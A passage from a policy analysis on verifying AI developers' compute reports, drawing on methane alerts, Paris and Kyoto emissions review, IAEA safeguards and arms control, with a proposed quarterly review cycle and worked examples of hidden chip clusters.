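Legal pressure seems to help get answers. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) report in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* that the nonprofit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to operators in 13 US states this year and that about half responded. Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, said the others didn't respond because incentives and penalties differ between states and because of a lack of staff. California enforces its methane rules with satellite data, but the federal government is weakening its own rules, and the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the EU's.

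*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, written by the International Energy Agency with UNEP's methane observatory, advises governments to give officials the legal power to demand answers. It proposes a deadline of 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent. Under the 30-day deadline, officials pass the alert to the operator within two days. The operator then has ten days to find the source and either fix it or plan a fix. Officials have another ten days to verify the answer, and the last eight days are for recording the case and reporting to UNEP.

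For AI, even 30 days may be too long. At 40% of peak speed, Northgate's 50,000 disputed H100-equivalents could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six days, although they would need about two months to reach California's 10^26. Methane operators also have a reason to cooperate, since they can sell the gas they stop losing, but a developer hiding chips gains nothing by explaining them. But there are few large AI developers, so a reviewer could follow up with each one personally, whereas UNEP had more than 900 unanswered sources in 2025.

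### Who the outside trackers are

A developer questioned about a mismatch will reasonably ask who produced the conflicting figure and who paid for it. The donors to UNEP's methane observatory include the European Commission, the governments of Germany, Australia, Japan and Canada, and Google's charitable arm. Some of these donors have an interest in the findings, but the observatory initiated a study that reflected badly on an Australian mine.

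Epoch AI depends largely on philanthropic grants. OpenAI also paid for Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath, which Epoch AI did not disclose publicly until a month after releasing the test. This funding does not directly affect Epoch AI's data center estimates, but a rival of OpenAI might raise it. C4ADS openly argues for stricter enforcement of US export controls, so China is unlikely to accept it as neutral. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis sell their research to investors, who may profit from knowing a number before others.

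Their methods also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. UNEP publishes key datasets and code. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and error calculations, and has described a mistake it made about Microsoft's Fairwater site. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its detailed data for paying customers.

Critics can use open data to find a tracker's errors, as they did with Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions from individual power plants, roads and other sources worldwide. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024) compared its figures for 1,791 US power plants with a more detailed estimate. For the 96% of plants where Climate TRACE had not used AI, its figures were 50% too low on average, and only 8.7% were within 20% of the comparison figure. This was mainly because Climate TRACE had assumed that each plant ran at the national average share of its capacity.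 A tracker that assumed the same occupancy for every data center would make a similar mistake.

For the other 4% of plants, Climate TRACE had used AI, and the average error was only about 1%. But estimates for individual plants were often far off, with a standard deviation of 46%, so even these figures are much better for estimating a total than for accusing one plant. A later study found that Climate TRACE underestimated CO2 from vehicles in US cities by an average of 70%, according to Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE*. Climate TRACE (2023) had acknowledged that its data were not free of errors. A closed tracker might be just as inaccurate without anyone finding out.

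No tracker covers all countries equally well. Epoch AI's database is mostly American, so it accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced. C4ADS found 56 restricted Nvidia chips at Chinese universities and research institutions, but it counted only chips that the available documents named. China could make such searches harder by publishing less.

AI trackers also depend more on private image sellers. UNEP gets much of its data from public satellites, and its alerts continued after operators lost contact with the methane satellite MethaneSAT in 2025. But Epoch AI buys its high-resolution images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to images that the US had bought from Vantor, then called Maxar. A government that did not want outsiders to examine its data centers might put similar pressure on a seller.

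### What standing their figures should have

There is a good case for keeping these figures out of formal reviews altogether. Trackers find the most in open countries, where permits and newspapers are plentiful, so developers there would get most of the questions and a secretive government might get none. Operators would learn which signs trackers look for and could hide them. An honest developer might have to reveal commercial secrets to correct a tracker's mistake. A tracker that relies on a few donors could close, leaving reviewers with no comparable figures for later years.

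These are strong arguments against penalizing a developer because of an outside estimate, especially since most developers with a gap like Northgate's might be honest. They are weaker arguments against asking a developer about the gap, because without outside figures a reviewer would have only the developer's own account of what it owns. Northgate could also answer privately with one month of meter readings.

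A review body should therefore accept an outside estimate as grounds for an inquiry, but not as a replacement for the declared figure. It could accept estimates only from trackers that publish their method, error range and corrections, and that mark every input taken from the developer. If the developer did not answer by the deadline, the review body could publish both figures and list the declaration as unverified. UNEP already publishes which of its alerts have received an answer. The review body could also buy images of sites in every participating country to reduce the bias against open countries.

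The trackers also need testing. In 2024, UNEP's observatory had 15 commercial and academic groups measure methane releases of undisclosed size at a French industrial site. Most groups reliably detected the gas, but their estimates of the amount varied greatly in accuracy. Epoch AI calculated its factor of 1.4 itself. Reviewers could get an independent σ for the test if cloud companies let several trackers estimate the number of chips at a few dozen sites where an auditor had already counted them.

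## Expert review that cannot impose penalties

A body that questions AI developers about mismatches needs rules on who asks the questions, what they may see and what happens if the answers are poor. Climate negotiators have written detailed rules of this kind. Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers can ask for almost anything relevant to a country's report and publish their conclusions, but they cannot impose penalties.

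### A Paris review from start to finish

The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) sets out how expert review teams are formed. Governments nominate experts to a roster, and the UN climate secretariat picks a team from it for each report. The experts must first complete a training course, and they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each team has specialists for the main parts of the report and two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

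| When | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 14 weeks before the review week | The secretariat and the country agree on dates |
| At least 10 weeks before | The secretariat picks the team |
| At least 4 weeks before | The team sends its first questions, which the country should answer within two weeks |
| Review week | The team questions the country's experts and gives them its draft findings |
| Within 2 months afterwards | The team sends a draft report |
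| Up to 1 month later | The country comments |
| Within 1 month of the comments | The team finishes the report, which the secretariat publishes |

The whole process should take at most 12 months. Developing countries that need more time get three weeks to answer questions and three months to comment.

The review team normally visits a country for its first report and at least twice in ten years, but every visit needs the country's consent. For other reviews, the experts meet in one central location or work remotely. The country can mark information as confidential if it gives a reason. The reviewers may still use that information, but they must keep it confidential even after the review ends.

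The review team makes a "recommendation" if a country has not met a mandatory rule, but can only offer an "encouragement" if the rule is optional. The team is not allowed to make political judgments, assess whether a country's climate target or policies are adequate, or question a developing country's statement that it lacks the capacity to follow a stricter rule.

These limits can leave reviewers dependent on the country's own account. Some governments have promised deeper cuts on conditions such as receiving foreign finance. Under the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), a review team has to ask the government whether those conditions were met and should not decide this itself.

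The gentle approach comes from Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, which requires a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". The compliance committee follows the same approach. It writes to countries that have not submitted a mandatory report, asks why, and offers to put them in touch with sources of money and advice. If a country reports badly, the committee can discuss the problem only if there are "significant and persistent inconsistencies" and the country agrees. In July 2026 the committee was still working out what "significant" and "persistent" mean, according to the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

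### The first reviews

In the first half of 2025, 225 experts took part in 29 reviews, 25 of which were held in the country under review (UNFCCC, *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity*, 2025). By 10 July 2026, the total number of reviews had reached 84, and the compliance committee had received 43 final reports.

That pace is too slow for a two-year cycle. In January, the UNFCCC's *Webinar on the progress of ETF implementation under the Paris Agreement* (2026) gave a target of 60 reviews for the year and warned that the planned reviews would exceed the budget. By July, about 133 countries had submitted first reports. Even if the secretariat meets its target, more than 20 of those countries will still be waiting for a review when the second reports are due at the end of December.

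In the 17 published reviews that the secretariat analyzed, the most common criticism of inventories was that countries had not explained their methods and data well enough. Fifty review teams also asked the secretariat for help with about 300 difficult questions, about six per review. The UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) acknowledges that teams had been handling progress toward climate targets in different ways. In May 2026 the lead reviewers agreed on common guidance for eight disputed points but could not settle two others.

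Countries found the process laborious. According to *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a training presentation by Transparency Partnership, answering questions takes a lot of time, reviewers find many small inconsistencies, and some countries lack the data or staff to act on every recommendation. The second reports will be the first chance to see how many recommendations countries acted on.

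### Whether review improves the numbers

Industrialized countries have had their inventories reviewed for much longer, so there is better evidence about them. Pulles (2017), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, estimated the workload from a survey of reviewers and UN staff, 46 of whom replied. Reviewing one country took about 150 working days if the team visited and 83 if it did not. The total for about 40 countries was roughly 4,000 working days a year.

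Pulles then looked at how countries' estimates for a single year, 2008, changed over five successive inventories. Outside forestry and other land use, most changes to the main sectors were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many increases as decreases. National totals are typically uncertain by 3–8%, so the revised figures were not measurably closer to the truth than the old ones. Pulles considered the process out of proportion to the task.

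But Pulles still concluded that the reviews had made the inventories more transparent and complete, and had probably deterred cheating. If governments report honestly because they expect a review, their figures will not change much after it. The study also began with inventories submitted in 2007, several years after the reviews started, so it would have missed any large early corrections.

A more serious problem is that stable figures can be wrong. These reviews include no independent measurements, and Britain's inventory went through them while its figure for HFC-134a emissions was about twice what the air readings implied.

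Pulles recommended that reviewers save time by ignoring any issue smaller than a third or a half of the inventory's uncertainty. Britain's HFC-134a error was about 4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or less than 1% of the national total, so reviewers following this advice would probably have ignored it. The advice may be reasonable for keeping a total accurate, but it would be bad for detecting deception, because a small discrepancy can be the first sign of a large one.

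### Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Paris Agreement's predecessor, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, was stricter. If a country did not correct a faulty estimate, reviewers could recommend replacing it with a deliberately cautious one. They could also refer a breach of the reporting rules to an enforcement branch, which could suspend the country from international emissions trading.

Greece was the first country the branch suspended, in April 2008. Responsibility for the Greek inventory had passed from one institution to another, and a review team that visited Athens in 2007 had doubted that the new arrangements could produce reliable reports. Greece reorganized the work and went through another review, and the branch restored its trading rights in November 2008. The reviewers had found a weak system but had not accused Greece of hiding emissions. The suspension gave the government a reason to fix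 the system quickly.

The penalty depended on Greece wanting to stay in the system. The United States had never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Canada was on course to exceed its target by a large margin, and the Protocol would have deducted 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne over the limit. Canada's environment minister said complying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

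Negotiators gave up such penalties in the Paris Agreement and got nearly every country to take part. Facilitation has had some success since. In April 2025, 37 countries had at least one mandatory report outstanding, according to the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (2025). By July 2026 the number had fallen to 14. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026) also credits the committee with helping to secure 106 late climate plans. But many governments were only a few months late when the committee first wrote to them, and some would have finished without a letter. Twelve countries that owed a plan or a report had not answered any of the committee's notifications.

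### When a country stops reporting

In April 2025 the United States missed the UN deadline for its annual emissions inventory for the first time in nearly 30 years. Government staff had already compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it (The Daily Climate, *Trump administration stalls climate pollution report as U.S. emissions progress slows*). On 27 January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee has no role once a country has left (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026).

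Outsiders can still estimate American emissions. In October 2026, UN scientists reported that the United States was the only major economy whose emissions had risen dramatically the year before, according to NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026). But reviewers no longer have a detailed official account that they can question line by line. A freedom of information request also works only while someone in the government is still doing the calculations.

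An AI developer that stopped reporting would leave a larger gap. Outsiders could use sales and cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it had, but they would have almost no way to tell how it divided them between training and other work. Public records requests might not help either. New York, for example, exempts safety incident reports from them.

### Who reviews AI developers now

*Toward Trustworthy AI* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI developers should make claims that others could verify and hold them to. The arrangements that have followed are voluntary, and none is mainly meant to check compute.

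In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot stop METR from publishing a report. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within a defined scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

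The external auditors that six companies have promised under the White House Accord could eventually cover more of the industry, but the companies themselves will hire them. President Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs the only international scheme of the four. Its reporting framework supports the Hiroshima Process, under which the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers, but no expert team checks them against evidence. About 20 organizations took part in the first round.

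| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | Access | Publication | Formal consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris review | UN secretariat | Answers to questions, and visits by consent | Full report without confidential data | A recommendation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each group | Within an agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay | None |
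| White House Accord auditors | Each company | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
| OECD framework | No reviewers | – | The company's own answers | None |

METR's staff can probably see far more of Anthropic than a climate team sees of a government in a week. An assessor with that access could open job logs and ask engineers what a cluster was doing, which would make many checks on chip use much easier. But a climate team's position is more secure, because a country that stays in the Paris Agreement has to undergo review and cannot choose its reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement after a damaging report.

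Anthropic compared METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. METR also now works inside two competing companies, so a dispute with either could affect a large part of the outside scrutiny of the industry.

### The nuclear agency's evaluation of whole countries

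The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a more demanding model. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the nuclear material the government had declared and missed a secret weapons program. The agency has since moved toward judging a country's nuclear activities as a whole, including whether its declaration is complete.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests borrowing parts of this process. The IAEA evaluates each country roughly once a year using three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, such as news stories, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare all three. If a government declares no enrichment work but its scientists publish papers about it, the discrepancy has to be explained.

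Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail.

- A public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments would be the easiest, because it needs no permission from developers. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts check those for the countries assigned to them.
- Voluntary reports that go beyond legal duties, for example on compute use, come second, since they depend on companies' willingness.
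- A full list of the hardware in every data center, filed in confidence, would be the hardest. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no central body exists that could demand it.

The last rating may be too pessimistic for a single country. President Biden's 2023 order on large clusters showed that a government can demand at least part of such a list without any international body. Epoch AI and other outside trackers have already compiled much of the compute data for the database.

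Evaluating all the evidence about a country together would bring the greatest benefit. A review of one developer's report can check that developer's chips, but it will not reveal whether 30,000 others went to an unknown company. An evaluator responsible for the whole country would compare every developer's report with chip imports, electricity data and building permits, and would have to account for any chips, electricity use or buildings the reports didn't cover.

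The IAEA's inspectors cannot impose penalties either. They report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. Diplomats therefore decide what consequences a technical finding has, and these can be serious.

### Candor or consequences

People are more willing to admit mistakes when doing so cannot hurt them. Countries in the Paris system are supposed to list the weak points in their own reports, which saves reviewers from finding them. Under Kyoto, a government that volunteered the same information might have helped build a case against itself. An engineer who knew that a developer had left a failed run out of its compute report would likewise be more willing to say so if the review could not lead to penalties.

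Aviation gives some support for this view. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others about safety problems, including their own errors. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report a violation promptly, and the program has received well over a million reports. But the waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

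That exception is important because rivals worry most about deliberate cheating. Suppose two countries agree to limit their training runs, and one of them hides 50,000 H100-equivalents. Under a review like the Paris one, the cheating country could refuse a visit and give vague answers, and the reviewers could only recommend improvements. The review might take 12 months, in which the hidden chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, six times California's threshold. The other country would have limited its own training for a year and received only a report in return. A government that expected this would probably rely on its own intelligence agencies or refuse to sign.

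So a facilitative review is good at finding and correcting honest errors, but it gives rivals little reason to restrain themselves. Penalties can help only if the reporting party has something to lose by leaving, as Greece did and Canada apparently did not. For AI, the most obvious penalty is to withhold new chips. An exporting country could make its licenses conditional on a completed review, but that would give it little leverage over a country that makes its own chips, and would put no pressure on the exporting country itself. Between two large powers, the consequence of one refusing review might simply have to be that the other is no longer bound by the limit.

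Kyoto and the IAEA both kept the experts separate from the people who decided on consequences. An AI regime could do the same. It could also protect candor, as aviation does, by penalizing developers for concealing chips or falsifying logs but not for errors they corrected before reviewers asked about them.

### A review cycle for compute reports

No regulator reviews AI compute reports this way yet, but the earlier examples suggest how one could. Suppose a review body covers the 20 largest developers, and each files an itemized report every quarter.

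| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files its report, and its data center hosts and chip suppliers file theirs |
| 10 | Reviewers compare these reports with each other and with outside estimates, and send questions |
| 20 | The developer answers with evidence, such as invoices or meter readings |
| 20–40 | Reviewers inspect a sample of logs and, once a year, visit sites that they choose |
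| 50 | The developer receives the draft findings and has a week to comment |
| 60 | The review body publishes a summary and marks each main figure as verified or unverified |

The review body would pick the reviewers from a roster, as the UN secretariat does, and charge all developers a fee to pay for them. It would need rules on conflicts of interest, since many people with the right skills have worked for a leading AI developer or own shares in one. Details such as a model's size could go in a confidential annex.

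The workload looks manageable. If the annual review with visits took 150 working days, as in Pulles's survey, and each of the other three quarterly checks took 20, reviewing 20 developers would take 4,200 working days a year. That is about what the UN's inventory reviews used to take, or the work of around 20 full-time staff. The estimate is rough, because auditing computer logs may take more or less time than checking emissions from farms and power stations.

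Reviewers could adopt a version of Pulles's rule and skip errors that would change a figure by less than 10%, a third of the European Commission's tolerance. They would need an exception near legal thresholds, since an error of only 5% would determine whether Larkfield's model had crossed the EU threshold. They should also investigate a small error if it suggests that somebody altered a record.

Sixty days is much faster than the Paris process, but a large hidden cluster could still finish a training run in that time. The review body would therefore need the power to question a developer between reports if new evidence pointed to a large gap.

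It should also decide in advance when reviewers can refer a case to a separate enforcement body, to avoid the compliance committee's long search for a definition. They could do so if a developer filed no report, refused a visit, or failed in two successive reviews to explain a gap between the two figures that was larger than their known errors could account for. The reviewers would pass on their evidence and the developer's reply. The enforcement body could then suspend the developer's access to new chips until a new review verified the developer's figures, much as Kyoto's enforcement branch kept Greece out of emissions trading until its inventory system was working again.

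## Where AI differs from greenhouse gases

The quarterly review cycle just described is a faster, stricter version of emissions reporting. That may not be enough, because greenhouse gases have several properties that make slow, public and forgiving review workable, and AI computing lacks most of them. But AI computing also has some properties that make it easier to check than emissions.

### A proxy for the harm

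A tonne of methane has the same effect whoever emits it, while compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Baker and colleagues note that even if a verifier proved that a model took fewer operations than a limit allowed, someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the risk. Unlike an accurate methane report, an accurate compute report can therefore fail to track the risk that the limit is meant to address.

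Every later step in verification depends on the choice of unit, and compute is an imperfect unit for AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". Arms negotiators have relied on proxies for a century. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, which is a crude measure of a navy's strength, but the parties could agree on how to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder work on larger warheads. A compute limit needs more frequent revision than a displacement limit because the capability developers can get from each training FLOP grows several-fold every year.

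### No atmosphere to sample

Training runs leave less lasting physical evidence than emissions do, which weakens outside monitoring more than other verification methods. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average, but the heat from a training run disperses within hours. The finished model fits on a few disks, and an inspector who arrives a month later may find the same chips being used to answer customers' questions.

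The best substitute for atmospheric evidence is the stock of chips, which lasts for years and limits how much AI development anyone can hide. People also remember what they worked on. Baker and colleagues list people who might know about an undeclared data center, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and employees in procurement and finance. But a government can falsify records and intimidate witnesses on its own territory, whereas it could not have removed the CFC-11 that had already reached Hawaii.

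### Proving that nothing is missing

AI development has no equivalent of the shared atmosphere in which emissions can be measured, so it is much harder to prove that something did not happen. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but proving that it has none is harder. They explain that verifiers usually concentrate on declared sites and activities, search separately for undeclared ones, and count a finite input where there is one.

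Baker and colleagues distinguish claims that need a correct declaration, claims that need a complete one, and claims that need both. If a company promises to run the model it advertises and not a cheaper one, a verifier only has to check that the company's account of that work is correct. A cap on how many chips a company may own requires a complete list of chips, but the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips did. A promise not to train a certain kind of model requires both a complete list of chips and a correct account of how much computing went into development.

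A developer that cheats will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret training runs in declared buildings but only 20% of those in hidden ones, a careful cheat will use a hidden building and face a 20% chance of detection.

Scher and colleagues put less trust in declarations. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft agreement gives governments 120 days to find and register all but the smallest clusters on their territory, while other parties monitor the process. A government could still sabotage its own search, so the draft also relies on foreign intelligence and inspections on demand.

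None of the three groups promises certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a missile treaty he considered verifiable enough.

### How much one hidden project matters

By the IPCC's best estimate, a trillion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A country that hid 100 million tonnes of emissions would therefore add less than 0.0001°C of warming, and a 1% error in an emissions inventory is small enough to accept. But 1% of the world's AI chips is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Next year, 1% will be even more chips.

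Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is well regarded even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues could not accept a similar record for AI, because they believe a superintelligent system could cause human extinction, so nobody may build one prematurely "even once".

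How far this undermines the emissions model depends on what makes an AI system dangerous. If systems become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, any hidden cluster that can reach that level matters, and the cluster needed will shrink as algorithms improve. If the danger comes mainly from being far ahead of everyone else, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP matters less once other developers openly train with ten times as much compute. Baker and colleagues lean toward the second view. They doubt that anyone can hold back a given capability indefinitely, and want verification to give governments time to prepare defenses against the newest models. Scher and colleagues reply that at least one dangerous technology will probably be too hard to defend against.

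According to Harack and colleagues, countries accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Countries agreed to ban chemical weapons only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

An AI agreement could borrow a standard from the nuclear agency. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and to do so within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. A similar figure for chips would be

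significant number of chips = compute threshold ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds until detection)

If inspectors could detect a hidden cluster within 90 days, they could tolerate a gap of about 32,000 H100s in their count, assuming a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and chips running at 40% of peak speed. That is roughly the uncertainty in the earlier example of a country with a million H100s whose suppliers opened their delivery records. If detection took at most 30 days, the tolerable gap would be about 96,000.

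### What a report gives away

Countries publish their emissions inventories, and a rival can do little with the knowledge of how much coal a power station burned. Publication also lets outsiders find errors, as scientists did with Britain's figures for HFC-134a. An equally detailed AI report could reveal a developer's methods, help hackers or show an enemy which sites matter to the armed forces. These risks are a problem for expert review as well as publication, because in a review like the one under the Paris Agreement, the experts may come from rival countries.

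Harack and colleagues argue that transparency conflicts most with security when the information is very sensitive, when inspectors see more than they need, and when rivals could not have learned it by spying. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus could help foreign powers attack his regime. The ban on biological weapons lacks a verification system partly because inspectors might have seen biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

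Baker and colleagues distinguish between owning chips and using them. A report on how a developer uses its chips would have to include its models and algorithms, which a competitor could exploit at once. A list of data centers is less valuable. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments could therefore exchange figures on computing capacity much as they exchange emissions figures, though perhaps in confidence.

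To verify how AI is used, Baker and colleagues propose that reviewers run an agreed program on the developer's files inside secured hardware and see only a "pass" or "fail" result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. However, attackers could probably break the current hardware protections.

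Scher and colleagues are more willing to risk leaks to prevent superintelligence. They would require American and Chinese inspectors on site to examine the developer's code and data before approving any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Even so, they would give foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence sites and rely more on automatic checks there. A government that wanted to cheat would choose one of those sites. Harack and colleagues suggest specialized hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips without learning exactly where they are. They think acceptable compromises are likely for most agreements, but not for detailed rules on AI in weapons.

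Outside evidence about AI may also be kept secret. Atmospheric scientists publish what they find, but an intelligence agency that discovers a hidden data center may keep quiet to protect its source.

### Reports that arrive too late

World emissions grow by about 1% a year, so a two-year-old global total, like the figures in the first Paris reports, is still a good guide to current emissions. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a two-year-old figure would be only 16% of current capacity. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, but even at 1.5-fold a year, a two-year-old figure would be less than half of current capacity.

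Quarterly reports are much better but still go out of date. If a developer growing at the 2.5-fold rate files a correct count and reviewers verify it 60 days later, the count by then omits 14% of the developer's chips. That share rises to nearly a third just before reviewers verify the next quarter's count.

Delay also makes cheating more attractive. Harack and colleagues explain this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose again and again whether to keep a bargain. Suppose each side gains 3 a year if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a side that cheats alone gains 5. Once one side detects cheating, both cheat from then on. Complying is then the better choice if

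δ^d ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

where d is the number of years until detection and δ is the value a side places today on a gain one year from now. If δ is 0.6, the bargain holds when detection takes one year (0.6), but fails when it takes two (0.36). The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If one successful project gave the cheat a permanent advantage, the other side would have to discover it before it finished.

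Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking declarations rises roughly in proportion to how often they are checked. Monthly reviews would therefore need about three times as many staff as quarterly ones. A cheaper remedy is to report changes before they happen. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Reviewers could then add each delivery to the last count they had verified. Advance notice would keep the figures current when governments report honestly, but it would not reveal undeclared shipments.

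### Where AI is easier to check

Emissions inventories have to cover more than a billion vehicles, and the United States alone has hundreds of thousands of active oil and gas wells. AI chips depend on far fewer companies, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This should make chips easier to track, but the advantage may not last because China is building its own supply chain.

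Chips are also easier to count than most sources of emissions, and their number limits how much computing they could have done, whereas the number of gas wells doesn't limit how much gas they could have leaked in the same way. Baker and colleagues compared chips with the other things AI developers need and found that chips were the least intrusive to monitor.

The largest AI data centers are expensive and hard to hide. Since August 2024, the record for the largest has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and the record holders have included sites belonging to Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Harack and colleagues contrast AI, where training even a moderately important system costs at least tens of millions of dollars, with cyber weapons, which someone might build on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment.

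Finally, verifiers would have fewer parties to review. A handful of companies develop the leading AI models, while nearly 200 countries have duties under the climate convention. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover roughly four-fifths of that compute. The same two countries produce less than half of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels.

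An AI agreement would have so few parties that review would be easy but a refusal would be very damaging. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the agreement stopped covering about an eighth of the world's fossil CO2 emissions. If the United States left an AI agreement, that agreement would lose most of the computing it was meant to cover.

### Climate reporting or arms control

Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements look to nuclear weapons more often than to climate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models feature prominently in proposals for monitoring and safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one set of proposals in which the IPCC is the model for a body that assesses the science, and the nuclear agency is a model for a body that monitors compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls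 the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding commitments with inspections.

Arms control began with much less inspection than it has now. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. On-site inspection came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. That treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different warhead. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

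Arms control negotiators chose commitments they could verify, while climate negotiators asked countries to report almost everything and accepted rough estimates where they had to. An AI agreement that limits training should follow the arms control approach and avoid thresholds so low that someone could hide a violation in an ordinary-looking building.

The nuclear model has weaknesses of its own. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border detectors can find them, but chips give off no radiation. The nuclear regime also took decades to build. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic and compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to taking off without air-traffic control noticing. That may be true of a large run in a declared data center, but a developer could also use an undeclared one.

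Whether climate reporting or arms control is the better model depends on the claim. Climate reporting suits claims about how many chips a company owns or how much compute went into a model, because readers want a figure with an error range and can wait for a correction. Arms control suits a promise not to do something, because a rival needs to discover a violation in time to respond. The same chip count can fit either model, since it is like an emissions figure when a company publishes it in an annual report and like a missile count when a treaty caps chips.

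Neither model works well for claims about how a developer divided its computing between purposes. Nuclear inspectors can detect fuel diverted from a reactor to a weapon because the missing fuel leaves a gap in the stock, but a chip switched from safety research to product development stays in its rack, so counting chips would not reveal the change. An embedded assessor who can read the job logs would be more useful.

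### What has to change

The table takes the four main features of emissions reporting and gives the changes each needs before it can work for AI.

| Feature | Why it works for emissions | What must change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared unit | A tonne of a gas has the same effect whoever emits it | Developers report chips by model and FLOP by job. Regulators date every limit and test it against what models can do. |
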